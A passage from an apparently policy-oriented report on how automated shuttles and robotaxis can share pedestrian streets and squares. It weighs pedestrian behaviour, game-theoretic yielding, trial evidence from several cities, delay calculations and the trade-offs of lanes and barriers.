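Most of these comparisons have no control street and cover only a few years and small numbers of collisions. Few account for changes in how many people were walking or cycling. This matters most in a place like Elwick Square, where collisions could have dropped only because frightened people stopped using the middle. Police records also tend to miss falls and collisions between cyclists and pedestrians.

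### What carries over to automated vehicles

Calculations of gaps and stopping distances apply to any vehicle, and so does the need for a vehicle-free edge. The threshold of 100 vehicles an hour is also a sensible starting point for automated vehicles, because a car passing every 36 seconds interrupts conversation whether or not it has a driver. The threshold may be too strict for a shuttle at 10 km/h, since the one found in the laboratory rose as speeds fell, but none of these studies measured the effect at that speed.

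Even very light vehicle traffic can disturb pedestrians. The campus vehicle that Wang and colleagues studied in Sydney came through about once a week, yet people standing near its route moved out of the way 40 times. Its driver normally kept going unless someone blocked the way, so an automated vehicle that yielded more readily might displace fewer people.

Yielding rates for human drivers do not carry over to automated vehicles, because they reflect the choices of particular drivers. Drivers in Ashford at first gave way in only 37% of conflicts at the informal crossings, but an engineer could program an automated vehicle to give way every time it detects someone waiting there. A space that failed because drivers would not yield might therefore work if only automated vehicles used it, but they would share it with ordinary traffic for years. A slow shuttle on a narrow strip will hold back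 the cars behind it, which may be welcome, but on a wide unmarked square drivers can go around it through the people on foot.

Large numbers of pedestrians also affect human drivers in ways that software may not reproduce. At the ten British sites, drivers gave way more often where there were more pedestrians. A second survey by Kaparias and colleagues, of 298 drivers, found that people were less willing to drive through a shared space with many pedestrians, especially if there were many children or older people. Traffic falls if these drivers take another route, but a robotaxi will avoid the street only if its operator's software accounts for the delay or the council forbids the route.

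The collision records are the weakest guide, since any improvement they show may depend on drivers being uneasy. Edquist and Corben warn that this caution could wear off, as it does at railway level crossings, where people who know the crossing are less likely to look for trains. The 28% yielding rate on Elliott Street, if it was a real decline, would be consistent with this. Software doesn't get used to a street, although an operator can change its behaviour overnight with an update. The shorter gaps on Exhibition Road are more likely to carry over to automated vehicles, because the drivers there had not changed and the narrower carriageway would help pedestrians in front of any vehicle.

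On this evidence, mixing suits a pedestrian street or square at least 10 metres wide, with a dozen shuttles an hour at 10 km/h and little other traffic. It doesn't suit a junction like Elwick Square with 850 vehicles an hour, where an automated vehicle needs ordinary crossings around it or a reserved lane. At intermediate flows of perhaps 100 to 200 vehicles an hour, the most useful step is to remove some of the human-driven traffic first. Royce suggested trying this on Darby Street by closing one entrance with bollards after 11 a.m., when loading ends.

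Of the four quantities, pedestrian numbers are the hardest to transfer from human drivers to automated vehicles. With human drivers, more pedestrians generally meant slower traffic and more yielding, so a crowded street counted as a good place to mix vehicles and pedestrians. An automated vehicle that stops for everyone may not get through the same crowd.

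## Checking that the vehicle can get through

If people know that a vehicle always stops for them, they have no reason to wait for it. On a busy street, so many may step out that it hardly moves. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. It is the main efficiency argument for separation, and for signs that ask people to let the vehicle pass. The strength of this argument depends on how often people stop the vehicle, whether they mean to, and how much each stop delays it.

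### The game of chicken

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) contains the best-known version of the argument. It compares crossing a street to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash and both lose far more.

A pedestrian and a driver play a similar game wherever no signal determines who goes first. The table gives invented losses for one encounter, in seconds of delay, with the pedestrian's loss first and the vehicle's second. A collision counts as a loss of a million seconds for each side.

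| | Vehicle keeps going | Vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 | 0 and 8 |
| Pedestrian waits | 5 and 0 | 5 and 8 |

A pedestrian does best to wait if they expect the vehicle to keep going, and to step out if they expect it to stop. The vehicle's best choice depends in the same way on what the pedestrian is expected to do. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which the pedestrian goes first and one in which the vehicle does, and which one occurs depends on what each is expected to do.

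Suppose the pedestrian thinks there is a probability *p* that the vehicle won't stop. Waiting loses 5 seconds, and stepping out loses *p* × 1,000,000 seconds on average, so stepping out is better only if *p* is below 5 in a million. Human drivers may be drunk or looking at a phone. If one in 10,000 fails to stop, stepping out loses 100 seconds on average, and the pedestrian waits even where the law gives them priority. If an automated vehicle fails to stop only once in a million encounters, the average loss falls to 1 second, so stepping out is always the better choice and the vehicle has no credible way to deter the pedestrian. A sober human driver would also rather lose 8 seconds than hit someone, so automation changes only how sure the pedestrian can be that the vehicle will stop.

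In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for planners, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined the result in 2050, with gridlock in Manhattan and children playing basketball in residential streets. Cities could put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or create more streets for walking and move drop-offs to the edge of the centre. Millard-Ball saw a possible benefit in slower cars as well as a loss, since more people might walk or cycle.

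The effect may be smaller in a shared space than on an ordinary road, because the vehicles are slower. If a collision at 10 km/h in the same example is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 50,000 seconds, stepping out is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 1 in 10,000. People would then be nearly as willing to step in front of a human driver as in front of an automated vehicle. Hulse notes that pedestrians in the British car park study described earlier already got priority over human drivers 65% of the time.

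Millard-Ball's conclusion assumes that people can tell which vehicles are automated, that these vehicles stop for everyone, and that people are willing to take advantage of this. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* drew the first condition from the paper. The game also leaves out courtesy and curiosity. Kalantari (2023) found that even human drivers and pedestrians, at crossings without signals, do not behave as the game's equilibrium predicts.

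### What people did around the Greenwich pods

Hulse tested the idea that people would feel safer around automated vehicles and so take more risks. The study took place around the GATEway project's 2018 trials in Greenwich, London. Before the trials, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough used a seven-point scale to rate the risk of becoming a road casualty. They thought pedestrians would be at about the same risk among automated vehicles as among human-driven ones, but that car passengers would be at greater risk in automated vehicles.

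Four electric pods then ran on a 3.4 km route that included a riverside path previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. Each carried up to three passengers and a steward, travelled at about 15 km/h and had "driverless" written on its body. Over five weeks in winter, mostly around lunchtime, two researchers watched 330 people encounter a pod. Of these, 66 were crossing its path and 264 were travelling along the same stretch. There were no collisions.

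Only 11% of the people crossing waited for the pod, while 48% crossed in front of it and 41% stepped out as it approached but went round behind it. Hulse notes that 35 to 40% of pedestrians wait on ordinary roads. Of those who crossed in front, 53% did so when the pod was 10 metres away or less, close enough to reach them before they had finished crossing if it did not slow down. But 19% of those who crossed in front sped up on the way, and 30% of those who went behind slowed down. Hulse interpreted this to mean that pedestrians were bold at first but became less so as the pod came closer.

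The sample is too small to support much more than that, since the 19% who sped up were only six people. Millard-Ball would also have predicted that few people would wait. The comparison with ordinary roads is unreliable in either direction, because the pods were slower than most cars and came rarely.

People passing the pods gave way much more readily. When a pod came towards them, 95% moved over. When one approached from behind, 73% moved over and 44% slowed down. People in groups were less likely to move than people on their own. Most people moved towards the open riverside, away from a construction hoarding on the other side. Before the trials, 54% of the 200 people observed on the same stretch had walked in the middle or spread across it.

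So the pods probably got along the path fairly easily, because pedestrians put up with the inconvenience. Hulse points out that one such encounter hardly matters, but repeated ones could become a nuisance, and some people might avoid the area. The researchers did not systematically record what the pods did, so the study cannot show how much time the pods lost. It also took place on a quiet path in winter, and a crowd leaving the nearby arena on a summer evening might have behaved differently.

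Two of the 264 people deliberately stopped or held up a pod. One man realised that a pod was behind him and stayed in front of it, making it follow at his pace, until he swore at it and let it pass. The other man put his face almost against the door to look in, which made the pod stop. Few people did this, but one determined person can hold up a vehicle that will not push past.

### Unawareness in Sydney

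In the campus videos that Wang and colleagues analysed, someone reacted to the hand-driven vehicle about once every 66 seconds. The longest delays came from people who did not know it was there. The vehicle waited two and a half minutes at the blocked entrance and 30 seconds behind three people standing with their backs to it on a narrow path.

Once people noticed the vehicle, they were mostly helpful. In 25 cases someone warned a companion that it was coming. A group playing with a ball in its path stopped their game, and one of them waved it through. The researchers saw no hostile behaviour and suggest that the visible driver, the vehicle's friendly appearance and the peaceful campus may partly explain this. Because a driver was present, the video is weak evidence of how people treat an empty vehicle.

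The choice of remedy depends partly on whether people are exploiting the vehicle or are unaware of it. A sound, a sign or a line on the ground could have helped the three people on the narrow path, but it would not have changed the behaviour of the man in Greenwich, who already knew the vehicle was behind him.

### Robotaxis since 2024

San Francisco residents have had time to learn how robotaxis behave, but the cars do not always stop for pedestrians. In December 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself trying to use a marked crossing near his home by taking one step off the kerb and waiting. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen cars from Waymo, the largest American operator, driving past. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied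 that its cars look for signs of intent, such as whether the person is moving forward.

A year later Waymo had made its cars more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a Waymo manager, as saying that overly passive cars become disruptive and that a "confidently assertive" style was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. One man found that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. With this driving style, a pedestrian who strides out still goes first, but one who hesitates at the edge may not. In a shared space, the people who hesitate are likely to include those who find traffic hardest to judge.

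Recent traffic data do not show pedestrians getting bolder on average. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) classifies encounters in which one side took avoiding action. Pedestrians gave way in 46% of these encounters with automated vehicles and 37% of those with human drivers. This may be partly because pedestrians find it hard to tell what automated vehicles will do. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) describes nine cases in which people hesitated in front of an automated car that was turning left. Some slowed down although the car made no sudden movement, and the researchers suspected that its steady speed looked like a refusal to yield. Human drivers often slowed earlier, which gave people a clearer cue to walk on.

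There is better evidence of deliberate obstruction by a few hostile people. The Washington Post interviewed four Waymo passengers who had experienced harassment or what felt like threats from people outside (*Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*, 2024). Barmann (*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026) describes a passenger who sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes one night in May 2026 while two men smashed its windscreen. He could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. These attacks are rare and took place on ordinary streets, but the same tactic would work in a square, where it is even easier to surround a vehicle.

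The evidence that people routinely exploit automated cars, for example by stepping out because they are sure the car will stop, is mostly anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion newsletter, argues that people in Phoenix are starting to learn that automated cars will not insist on their right of way. It gives no count of such cases, and its opening scene of a man strolling in front of a Waymo is imaginary.

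The largest standstills came mainly from crowds, heavy traffic and failed signals, rather than from pedestrians playing chicken with the vehicles. On 4 July 2026, according to a letter by San Francisco's mayor that Barmann quotes, robotaxis struggled as traffic and pedestrian numbers grew, and by the end of the fireworks they had become "immobilized in travel lanes". In December 2025, Waymos caused gridlock during a power cut because they could not get through junctions whose signals were out. Waymo points to its service at other big events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. But shared spaces have no signals and are partly meant for crowds, so a council has good reason to ask an operator how its vehicles cope with these conditions.

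### Why a short trial may mislead

People need time to learn that a vehicle will always stop. Hulse expected pedestrians to be cautious at first, then to adjust as they tried things out and saw what happened to others. If taking a risk saved them time, it could become a habit and eventually the norm. A five-week trial mostly records the early, cautious stage.

How often people encounter the vehicle matters as well as how many weeks it has been running. The Sydney vehicle ran for 14 months but came through only about once a week, for about six and a half minutes. Someone who worked on the campus might have seen it only a few times, and people were still gazing at it with curiosity in 42% of the recorded interactions. A dozen shuttles an hour would give regular visitors more encounters in a week than they could have had in Sydney in a year.

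The rules can also change during a long deployment, as Waymo's did, so pedestrians may have to learn again after a software update. Some people also learn to stay away. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which local residents reported avoiding the automated shuttle in Sion, Switzerland. As these people left, an observer who counted only conflicts would see fewer and might conclude that the street was working better. A council should therefore treat a smooth first month as weak evidence that the service will keep running smoothly, and repeat the same counts at the same hours some months later.

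### What the stops cost

A shuttle crossing a 300-metre shared space at 10 km/h takes 108 seconds if nobody stops it. If people make it stop six times and each stop adds 8 seconds, including braking and pulling away, the trip takes 156 seconds and the average speed falls to about 6.9 km/h. For a space of length *L*, a speed *v* and *n* stops that each add *d* seconds, the average speed is *L* / (*L*/*v* + *nd*).

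| Trip over 300 metres at 10 km/h | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| No stops | 108 s | 10 km/h |
| Six slowings to 5 km/h, for 10 metres each | 130 s | 8.3 km/h |
| Six stops of 8 seconds | 156 s | 6.9 km/h |
| Thirteen stops of 8 seconds | 212 s | 5.1 km/h |
| One blockage of 150 seconds | 258 s | 4.2 km/h |

Thirteen stops slow the shuttle to walking pace, so an able-bodied passenger would gain almost nothing by riding. People who cannot walk 300 metres would still need it.

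Six stops is one every 50 metres, which is not many for a crowded street. In *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles*, Pascucci, Rinke and colleagues (2017) tracked everyone on a 63-metre shared street beside a station in Hamburg during the busiest half hour of a Saturday afternoon. They found 409 situations in which a vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to come within 5 metres of each other, or one every 4.4 seconds. In many of these, the human driver slowed slightly or did not react at all. In the researchers' model, each extra pedestrian in a driver's way raised the odds that the driver would slow, rather than do nothing, by about 15%. A shuttle that stopped for every such situation could be stationary for most of the afternoon.

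The single blockage in the table is as long as the one at the entrance in Sydney, and it causes more delay than eighteen ordinary stops combined. If it happens on one trip in ten, it adds only 15 seconds to the average trip, but passengers on the blocked trip arrive two and a half minutes late and may miss a train. An operator therefore needs to know how long the worst delays are as well as the average.

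Removing the six stops saves 48 seconds. Raising the speed to 20 km/h saves 54 seconds, cutting the time for the same 300 metres from 108 seconds to 54. But with the braking assumed earlier for a shuttle with standing passengers, the higher speed also lengthens the stopping distance from 2.7 to 7.9 metres.

### Creeping, clearing the path, fewer vehicles and timed access

A vehicle can creep forward instead of stopping. If it slows to half speed early enough for the pedestrian to pass in front, it loses less than half as much time as it would by stopping, as the table shows. At 2 km/h an automated vehicle can stop in about a third of a metre, so creeping up to a crowd need not be dangerous if the vehicle's sensors work.

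The theory behind a more insistent version comes from *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018), which models an encounter as a series of small games of chicken. On each turn, both sides choose whether to go fast or slow. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but always keeps some chance of not yielding, so the other has a reason to give way. Because it would be indefensible for a vehicle to deliberately hit people, even occasionally, later versions of the model replace the threat of a collision with the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

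Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tried this with a real one-seat pod. Every half second its software chose between full and half speed according to the model. A person on board could cut the power. The 27 participants each made 20 crossings, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the contests. This figure is a poor guide to behaviour on a street, because the pod's top speed was 0.2 metres per second and participants had to put one foot on every floor tile to match its speed. The experimenter also moved the pod's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. Participants acted as if coming too close to the pod was only as bad as a three-second delay.

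The three emergency stops are the most telling result. The participants involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the person with the cut-off switch, and would have been less aggressive without the switch. Within 20 crossings they had learned that somebody would always stop the pod, and they took advantage of this. Regular visitors to a street could likewise learn that a creeping shuttle will always stop, and they would then no longer move out of its way.

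Until then, creeping gets the vehicle through by pressuring people to move, and most of that pressure falls on people who move slowly or haven't noticed the vehicle. Edging people out of the way is also hard to reconcile with the law in an Australian or New Zealand shared zone, where pedestrians have priority. It is more acceptable for the vehicle to slow early, leave room, and resume only once the person has cleared its path.

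Making the vehicle's path clearer suits a street where most people block the vehicle by accident. They can stop and chat elsewhere, and the vehicle can keep moving without pressing anyone to step aside. But pedestrians may avoid the path altogether, even during the long intervals between vehicles, and drivers or operators may treat it as theirs. A clearer path would have helped the pods very little in Greenwich, where nearly everyone already moved aside.

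Reducing the number of vehicles interrupts pedestrians less and keeps one blocked robotaxi from holding up a queue of others, but it does not make any one trip faster. If a council cuts a shuttle service from one every ten minutes to one every twenty, the average wait for people who arrive at random rises from five minutes to ten, which is far more than the 48 seconds lost to six stops. Less frequent vehicles may also surprise people more. The trade-off is better for robotaxis, because many of those passing through an area are empty or could go round it, so a limit on through trips would have little effect on their passengers.

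Timed access keeps vehicles out when the street is fullest and each trip would be slowest. Pedestrians lose nothing during those hours, but someone who has only visited in the vehicle-free afternoon may not expect a shuttle in the morning. Timed access disadvantages passengers who need to reach the street at busy times, including people who cannot walk from its edge. A stop just outside the space would help them, as would running the shuttle through at walking pace behind a steward. For events, the council and the operator can agree the closing times and the alternative route in advance, so that no vehicle enters a crowd it cannot get out of.

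## Separating the vehicle with a lane, kerb or barrier

A shuttle with a lane to itself stops less often, and people outside the lane know it won't drive where they are standing. But pedestrians lose part of the street's width and, if there is a barrier, the freedom to cross wherever they like.

### From a fenced lane to a reserved one

A barrier can keep the vehicle in its lane, keep people out of that lane, or both. A continuous fence does both and is the strongest form of separation. Most people can step over a kerb, so it mainly marks the edge of the lane, and many blind people use it to find that edge. Solid bollards stop a vehicle but let people walk between them. Planting discourages people from walking through, although a vehicle could drive over most bushes. The weakest form is a reserved lane that people may cross, which relies on paving or paint and on a rule about who may use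 it.

With human drivers, a barrier mainly serves to stop a car that leaves the road. An automated shuttle follows a set path, so the usual problem is a person in its lane. Bollards show people where the lane is but do little else to keep them out of it. They are more useful for robotaxis because they confine them to one strip.

Barriers have to be solid. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Tesla robotaxi boxed in by bollards drove out through them. A street closure without a solid barrier may not keep a robotaxi out either. That September a driverless Waymo entered a farmers' market in Denver, and TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) reports that nobody there knew how to stop it.

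CityMobil2, a European Union project that ran shuttles in seven cities between 2014 and 2016, linked the degree of separation to speed. Its *Final Report Summary* defines a segregated lane as one that only the shuttles may use, with physical protection to keep others out. The project wanted segregated lanes on main roads, where shuttles would travel at 40 km/h. In a dedicated lane the shuttle has priority, but people may walk, cycle or cross there, and the project might also admit drivers who agreed not to overtake, park or stop. A shared lane has no such precautions. Earlier driverless systems, such as the pods at Heathrow Airport, needed partly or wholly segregated tracks, and regulators certified them much like automated railways.

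### Trikala and La Rochelle

Two CityMobil2 trials provide the most detailed record of how people behave around a reserved lane and an open route. Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) analysed film from cameras on a ten-passenger Robosoft shuttle in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*. They report 22 hours of film in total, although the times they give for the two cities add up to just over 23.

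In Trikala, Greece, researchers filmed in January and February 2016 on a 2.5 km shuttle route through the town centre. Most of the route was a reserved lane, much of it on land that had held 800 parking spaces. In La Rochelle, France, they filmed for a week in March 2015 on a 1.7 km route, mostly in a wide space that the shuttle shared with pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The shuttles travelled at 7 to 14 km/h in both cities.

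Trained coders watched the film and noted each time someone entered the shuttle's path within about 5 metres, or changed course or stopped because of it. They could classify 516 of these encounters, which involved drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians.

| What the person did | Trikala (mostly reserved lane) | La Rochelle (mostly shared route) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed ahead of the shuttle | 125 (46%) | 61 (25%) |
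| Passed alongside it | 85 (31%) | 140 (57%) |
| Changed course | 36 (13%) | 27 (11%) |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 (8%) | 15 (6%) |
| Tested it | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| All classified encounters | 271 | 245 |

Encounters were about as frequent with the reserved lane in Trikala (about 22 an hour) as in La Rochelle (about 23). The kinds of encounter differed, and the layouts may explain much of that. Anyone crossing the street in Trikala had to cross the lane, often at a junction or zebra crossing, whereas people in La Rochelle could walk or cycle beside the shuttle and choose their route from a distance.

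In both cities, people were more likely to travel close beside the shuttle and less likely to cross in front of it where the route was narrow. Cyclists were the most likely to travel close beside it, for example on a one-way bridge in La Rochelle, where they squeezed alongside instead of waiting. Madigan and colleagues conclude that people leave as much room as they can, but the evidence for this is weaker because the tendency to change course on the wide parts of La Rochelle's route was not statistically significant.

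The coders also picked out 14 near misses, nine in Trikala (about one every 1.4 hours) and five in La Rochelle (about one every 2.2 hours). These are too few to show that Trikala's reserved lane was more dangerous. In ten of the 14, the shuttle would have reached the other person within a second if neither had changed speed or direction. Six of Trikala's nine happened at crossings or junctions. La Rochelle's mostly involved people who were sitting, standing or strolling near the route, including a woman with a pram who had her back to the shuttle and took longer than others to move.

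People deliberately tested the shuttle only five times. In Trikala a teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached, and two men, on separate occasions, jumped in front of it to see if it would stop. In La Rochelle two boys ran back and forth ahead of it, and a man in its path seemed to be communicating with the operator. A fence would have prevented most of this behaviour, but it was too rare to justify one. But most of these people had probably met a shuttle only once or twice, and regular users may behave differently.

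### Why the two cities are hard to compare

The cities differed in many ways besides the lane. La Rochelle's route ran past restaurants and tourist attractions, and its shuttles travelled in both directions. In Trikala the lane ran beside ordinary traffic, and the shuttle sometimes had to go round a parked car. It also had priority at every junction and did not have to obey the traffic lights, which appeared to confuse people. At zebra crossings, pedestrians stopped for the shuttle more often than expected, although they had right of way.

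Trikala's route was not fully separate, because its shuttle mixed with pedestrians and cyclists in one area and with cars in another. La Rochelle's route had some protection by the project's own definitions, since the final report says that the demonstrations used dedicated lanes and no shared ones.

The study counts encounters, not injuries. It groups someone who walked calmly across 4 metres ahead of a slow shuttle with someone who ran to get past it. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of people present, so a quiet street where everyone behaved riskily could look the same as a crowded one where few did. To isolate the effect of a lane, they would have needed film of the same street before and after the lane was built.

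Little newer evidence is available yet to compare with this. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) notes that the few real-world datasets on unstructured shared spaces are still small and that studies often overlook shuttles.

### Who moves out of a reserved lane

A study on a campus in Linköping, Sweden, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In *Investigating the behaviors of cyclists and pedestrians under automated shuttle operation*, Flötteröd, Pereira and colleagues (2022) filmed a corridor with a cycle path down the middle and walking space on either side. Shuttles used the cycle path at up to 14 km/h, and pedestrians could cross it anywhere. The researchers compared moments with and without a shuttle over three September weekdays.

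Pedestrians hardly changed their routes. About 7% used the cycle path when no shuttle was present and 5% when one was. They had evidently learned to keep off the path because of the bicycles. When a shuttle was within 10 metres, most stayed more than 4 metres to its side. There were also substantially fewer crossings while a shuttle was present.

Cyclists gave up far more space. The share using the path fell from 68% to 47%, and those who left it rode among the pedestrians. A lane may therefore unexpectedly displace some users, who then become a hazard to the people it was meant to help. The shuttle was present in only 2% of the data, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shift is large.

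Any lane also needs crossing points, and the shuttle has to yield reliably there. De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, filmed two eight-passenger Navya shuttles, with a top speed of 18 km/h, on a street route in Oslo. The shuttles failed to give way at pedestrian crossings in 26 to 50% of encounters. At the one site where they turned right, they failed to yield to cyclists going straight on in 38% of encounters. A fence that directs everyone to a crossing where the shuttle often does not yield could be worse than no fence.

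### Bushes, bollards or stones

The Sydney interviews and the 2012 survey by Kaparias and colleagues suggested that pedestrians want some separation from vehicles. In *Reimagining Shared (Space) Street Design*, Batista, Berghoefer and Friedrich (2023) asked which barrier pedestrians would choose.

In September and October 2022, 408 people watched animated videos of a level street modelled on one in Bad Rothenfelde, Germany. Vehicles and cyclists moved at 10 to 20 km/h. In every version, a change of paving separated the strip for vehicles from the walking areas. One version had only the change of paving, and the other three added bollards, bushes or stones along the edge. About half the participants saw the street from a pedestrian's viewpoint and half from a cyclist's, and each person ranked all four versions.

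Bushes were the first choice of 47% of participants, followed by bollards (26%), no barrier (15%) and stones (12%). Among those who saw the street on foot, 65% gave the lowest rank to the version without a barrier, which had only a change of paving.

The researchers also fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the rankings. It gives each option a score, with "no barrier" fixed at zero, and the chance that an option comes first is e^score divided by the sum of e^score for all four. Their scores give these chances:

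| View of the street | No barrier | Bollards | Bushes | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, more motor vehicles | 7% | 28% | 33% | 32% |
| Walking, more cyclists | 9% | 27% | 42% | 23% |
| Cycling, few pedestrians | 11% | 25% | 50% | 14% |
| Cycling, many pedestrians | 15% | 27% | 46% | 12% |

Cyclists clearly preferred bushes to stones, and may have worried about hitting a stone. From the viewpoint of a pedestrian beside motor traffic, which matters most here, people were almost evenly split between bushes and stones, but they much preferred any barrier to none.

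Bushes protect people less than bollards or stones do, so Batista and colleagues suggest that a sense of separation may matter more than physical protection. Another explanation is that people like greenery. The survey does not show which explanation is right, because bushes appeared only at the edge of the vehicle strip. The videos were silent, and none showed an automated vehicle. The sample was also young (61% were 30 or under), and the researchers recruited partly among people who work or study in transport planning.

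Bushes can also hide people from an automated vehicle's sensors. In CityMobil2's trial in Oristano, Sardinia, a bench blocked a laser mounted 25 centimetres above the ground. Later vehicles have higher sensors, but a hedge tall enough to feel protective can still hide a small child. If the vehicle passes half a metre from the hedge, a child running out of a gap at 3 metres per second is in its path in less than a fifth of a second, which is too little time to stop at any realistic speed. Low planting or a clear stretch on either side of each gap avoids this problem.

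### How much of the street a lane takes

The Navya shuttle in Oslo was 2.11 metres wide. With half a metre of clearance on each side, its lane is about 3.1 metres wide, or 26% of a 12-metre-wide street. Barriers take up extra width outside this clearance. The table assumes that bollards are 20 centimetres wide and planting strips are 1 metre wide.

| Lane in a 12-metre street | Width taken | Share of street | Left on each side |
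|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, no barrier | 3.1 m | 26% | 4.45 m |
| One lane, bollards on both sides | 3.5 m | 29% | 4.25 m |
| One lane, planting on both sides | 5.1 m | 43% | 3.45 m |
| Two lanes, no barrier | 5.7 m | 48% | 3.15 m |
| Two lanes, planting on both sides | 7.7 m | 64% | 2.15 m |

The rule that leaves 30% of the width on each side for pedestrians would give vehicles the middle 4.8 metres of this street. A single lane with bollards fits, but one with planting is slightly too wide and two lanes are much too wide. A short stretch seldom needs two lanes. A shuttle crosses 300 metres in under two minutes at 10 km/h, so shuttles that run every ten minutes in each direction can share one lane if the timetable has them pass each other outside it.

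On a 6-metre street, one lane would leave less than 1.5 metres on each side. NACTO's *Residential Shared Street*, guidance from American city transport officials, discourages marking a separate clear path on narrower shared streets. It also mentions two streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where benches and bollards roughly mark the vehicles' route, so objects that guide vehicles can also be useful to pedestrians.

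The lane would be empty nearly all the time. A shuttle 4.75 metres long takes 1.7 seconds to pass a given point at 10 km/h, so a dozen an hour would occupy that point for about 20 seconds in total. People lose little if they may walk in the lane, but a fence would keep them out of a quarter of the street for the whole hour. The loss is easier to accept where the space comes from cars, as in Trikala, where much of the lane replaced parking.

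### Losing the free crossing

A fence also makes people walk further. If it has a gap every 50 metres, someone who wants to go straight across from a random point has to walk to the nearest gap and back along the other side. This adds 25 metres on average, which takes about 18 seconds.

In the earlier example, six stops delayed a shuttle by 48 seconds. With a dozen shuttles an hour carrying ten passengers each, a fence that prevented all six stops would save passengers a total of 96 minutes every hour. Pedestrians would lose the same amount of time if about 320 of them an hour had to make the detour. On a busy shopping street, the fence would probably delay pedestrians by more than it saved passengers, and the shuttles would still have to slow down at the gaps. People who cross diagonally lose less time, because they can use a gap that is roughly on their way.

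Wang and colleagues cite research on British shared spaces in which people looked for pedestrian-only facilities, such as marked crossings, even when these lengthened their route. That makes sense in a place as busy as Elwick Square. The City of Minneapolis' *Shared Streets Study* also calls separation essential on shared streets with many vehicles, with measures such as contrasting paving and tactile warning strips. But with a shuttle every five minutes, there is little traffic to avoid, so a detour is much harder to justify.

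### Separation and speed

Critics of separation also worry that it will turn the space back into a road. *Lost in Transmission* (2024), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, notes that cities separated pedestrians from motor traffic as cars became faster. It warns that designing public space around automated vehicles could damage the social life of streets, and argues that manufacturers should adapt the vehicles instead. Where people have no separate space, it recommends a limit of 30 km/h, which it considers cheaper than protecting people everywhere they might walk. That is still too fast for a shared space, since the Forum's own figures put a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 10% when hit at 29 km/h.

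In *Dedicated Driverless Spaces*, Oakes-Ash, Tricker and colleagues (2018) propose certified routes that keep automated vehicles out of mixed traffic. This was partly because their data suggested that these vehicles might be up to ten times as likely to crash there as conventional ones, most likely, they thought, because human drivers could not anticipate them. That estimate comes from early test fleets, and robotaxis now carry passengers in ordinary traffic. Their argument about congestion has held up better. They expected pedestrians and cyclists to slow automated vehicles enough to make congestion worse, and thought a separate route would keep journey times reliable. They considered business parks and new developments among the places closest to ready, where a designer can plan the lane from the start and nobody loses a crossing they already use.

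A barrier that slows cyclists can let a shuttle travel faster. On one stretch in Oristano, a wall and a bench could hide someone 4.5 metres from the shuttle. CityMobil2 calculated that the shuttle could safely travel at 34 km/h if only pedestrians came out, but at only 8 km/h if cyclists might ride out at 25 km/h. If a gate or bumper slowed the cyclists to 10 km/h, the calculated safe speed was 25 km/h.

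The first two figures are consistent with requiring the shuttle to stop in the time someone takes to cover the 4.5 metres. A pedestrian at 6 km/h takes 2.7 seconds, and emergency braking at 3.5 metres per second squared can stop a shuttle travelling at 34 km/h in that time. With the barrier, the same rule would allow only about 20 km/h, not 25, or 14 km/h if the brakes take half a second to act. For a child running at 12 km/h, the 34 km/h figure falls to 17 km/h even with no braking delay.

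With a barrier in place, the operator can either keep the shuttle at its old speed with a larger margin for error, or run it faster and use up that margin. A council that builds a barrier for safety therefore needs to set the shuttle's speed in its agreement with the operator, or the barrier may shorten journey times instead of improving safety.

Separation can have a similar effect on human drivers. Hsu and Lee concluded in a 2017 survey that safe zones for pedestrians tend to make drivers less alert. Batista and colleagues, who cite the survey, reply that bollards or planting also make the vehicle strip look narrower, which slows drivers down. Hsu and Lee's concern applies mainly where human drivers use the same strip as the shuttle.

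On a long route, separating only part of the way can save passengers most of the time that separating all of it would. At 10 km/h, a route as long as Trikala's takes 15 minutes without stops. If the shuttle travels at 20 km/h in a protected lane for 2.2 km and at 10 km/h through a 300-metre shared square, the trip takes about eight and a half minutes. Fencing off the shuttle's path through the square as well would save about one more minute, but people could no longer cross where they like.

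## Providing for people who cannot see or judge the vehicle

In an unmarked square, a blind person has to find the shuttle's route by touch and the shuttle itself by ear. Both are difficult because a level surface has no edge to feel for and an electric motor makes very little noise.

### How blind people use a kerb

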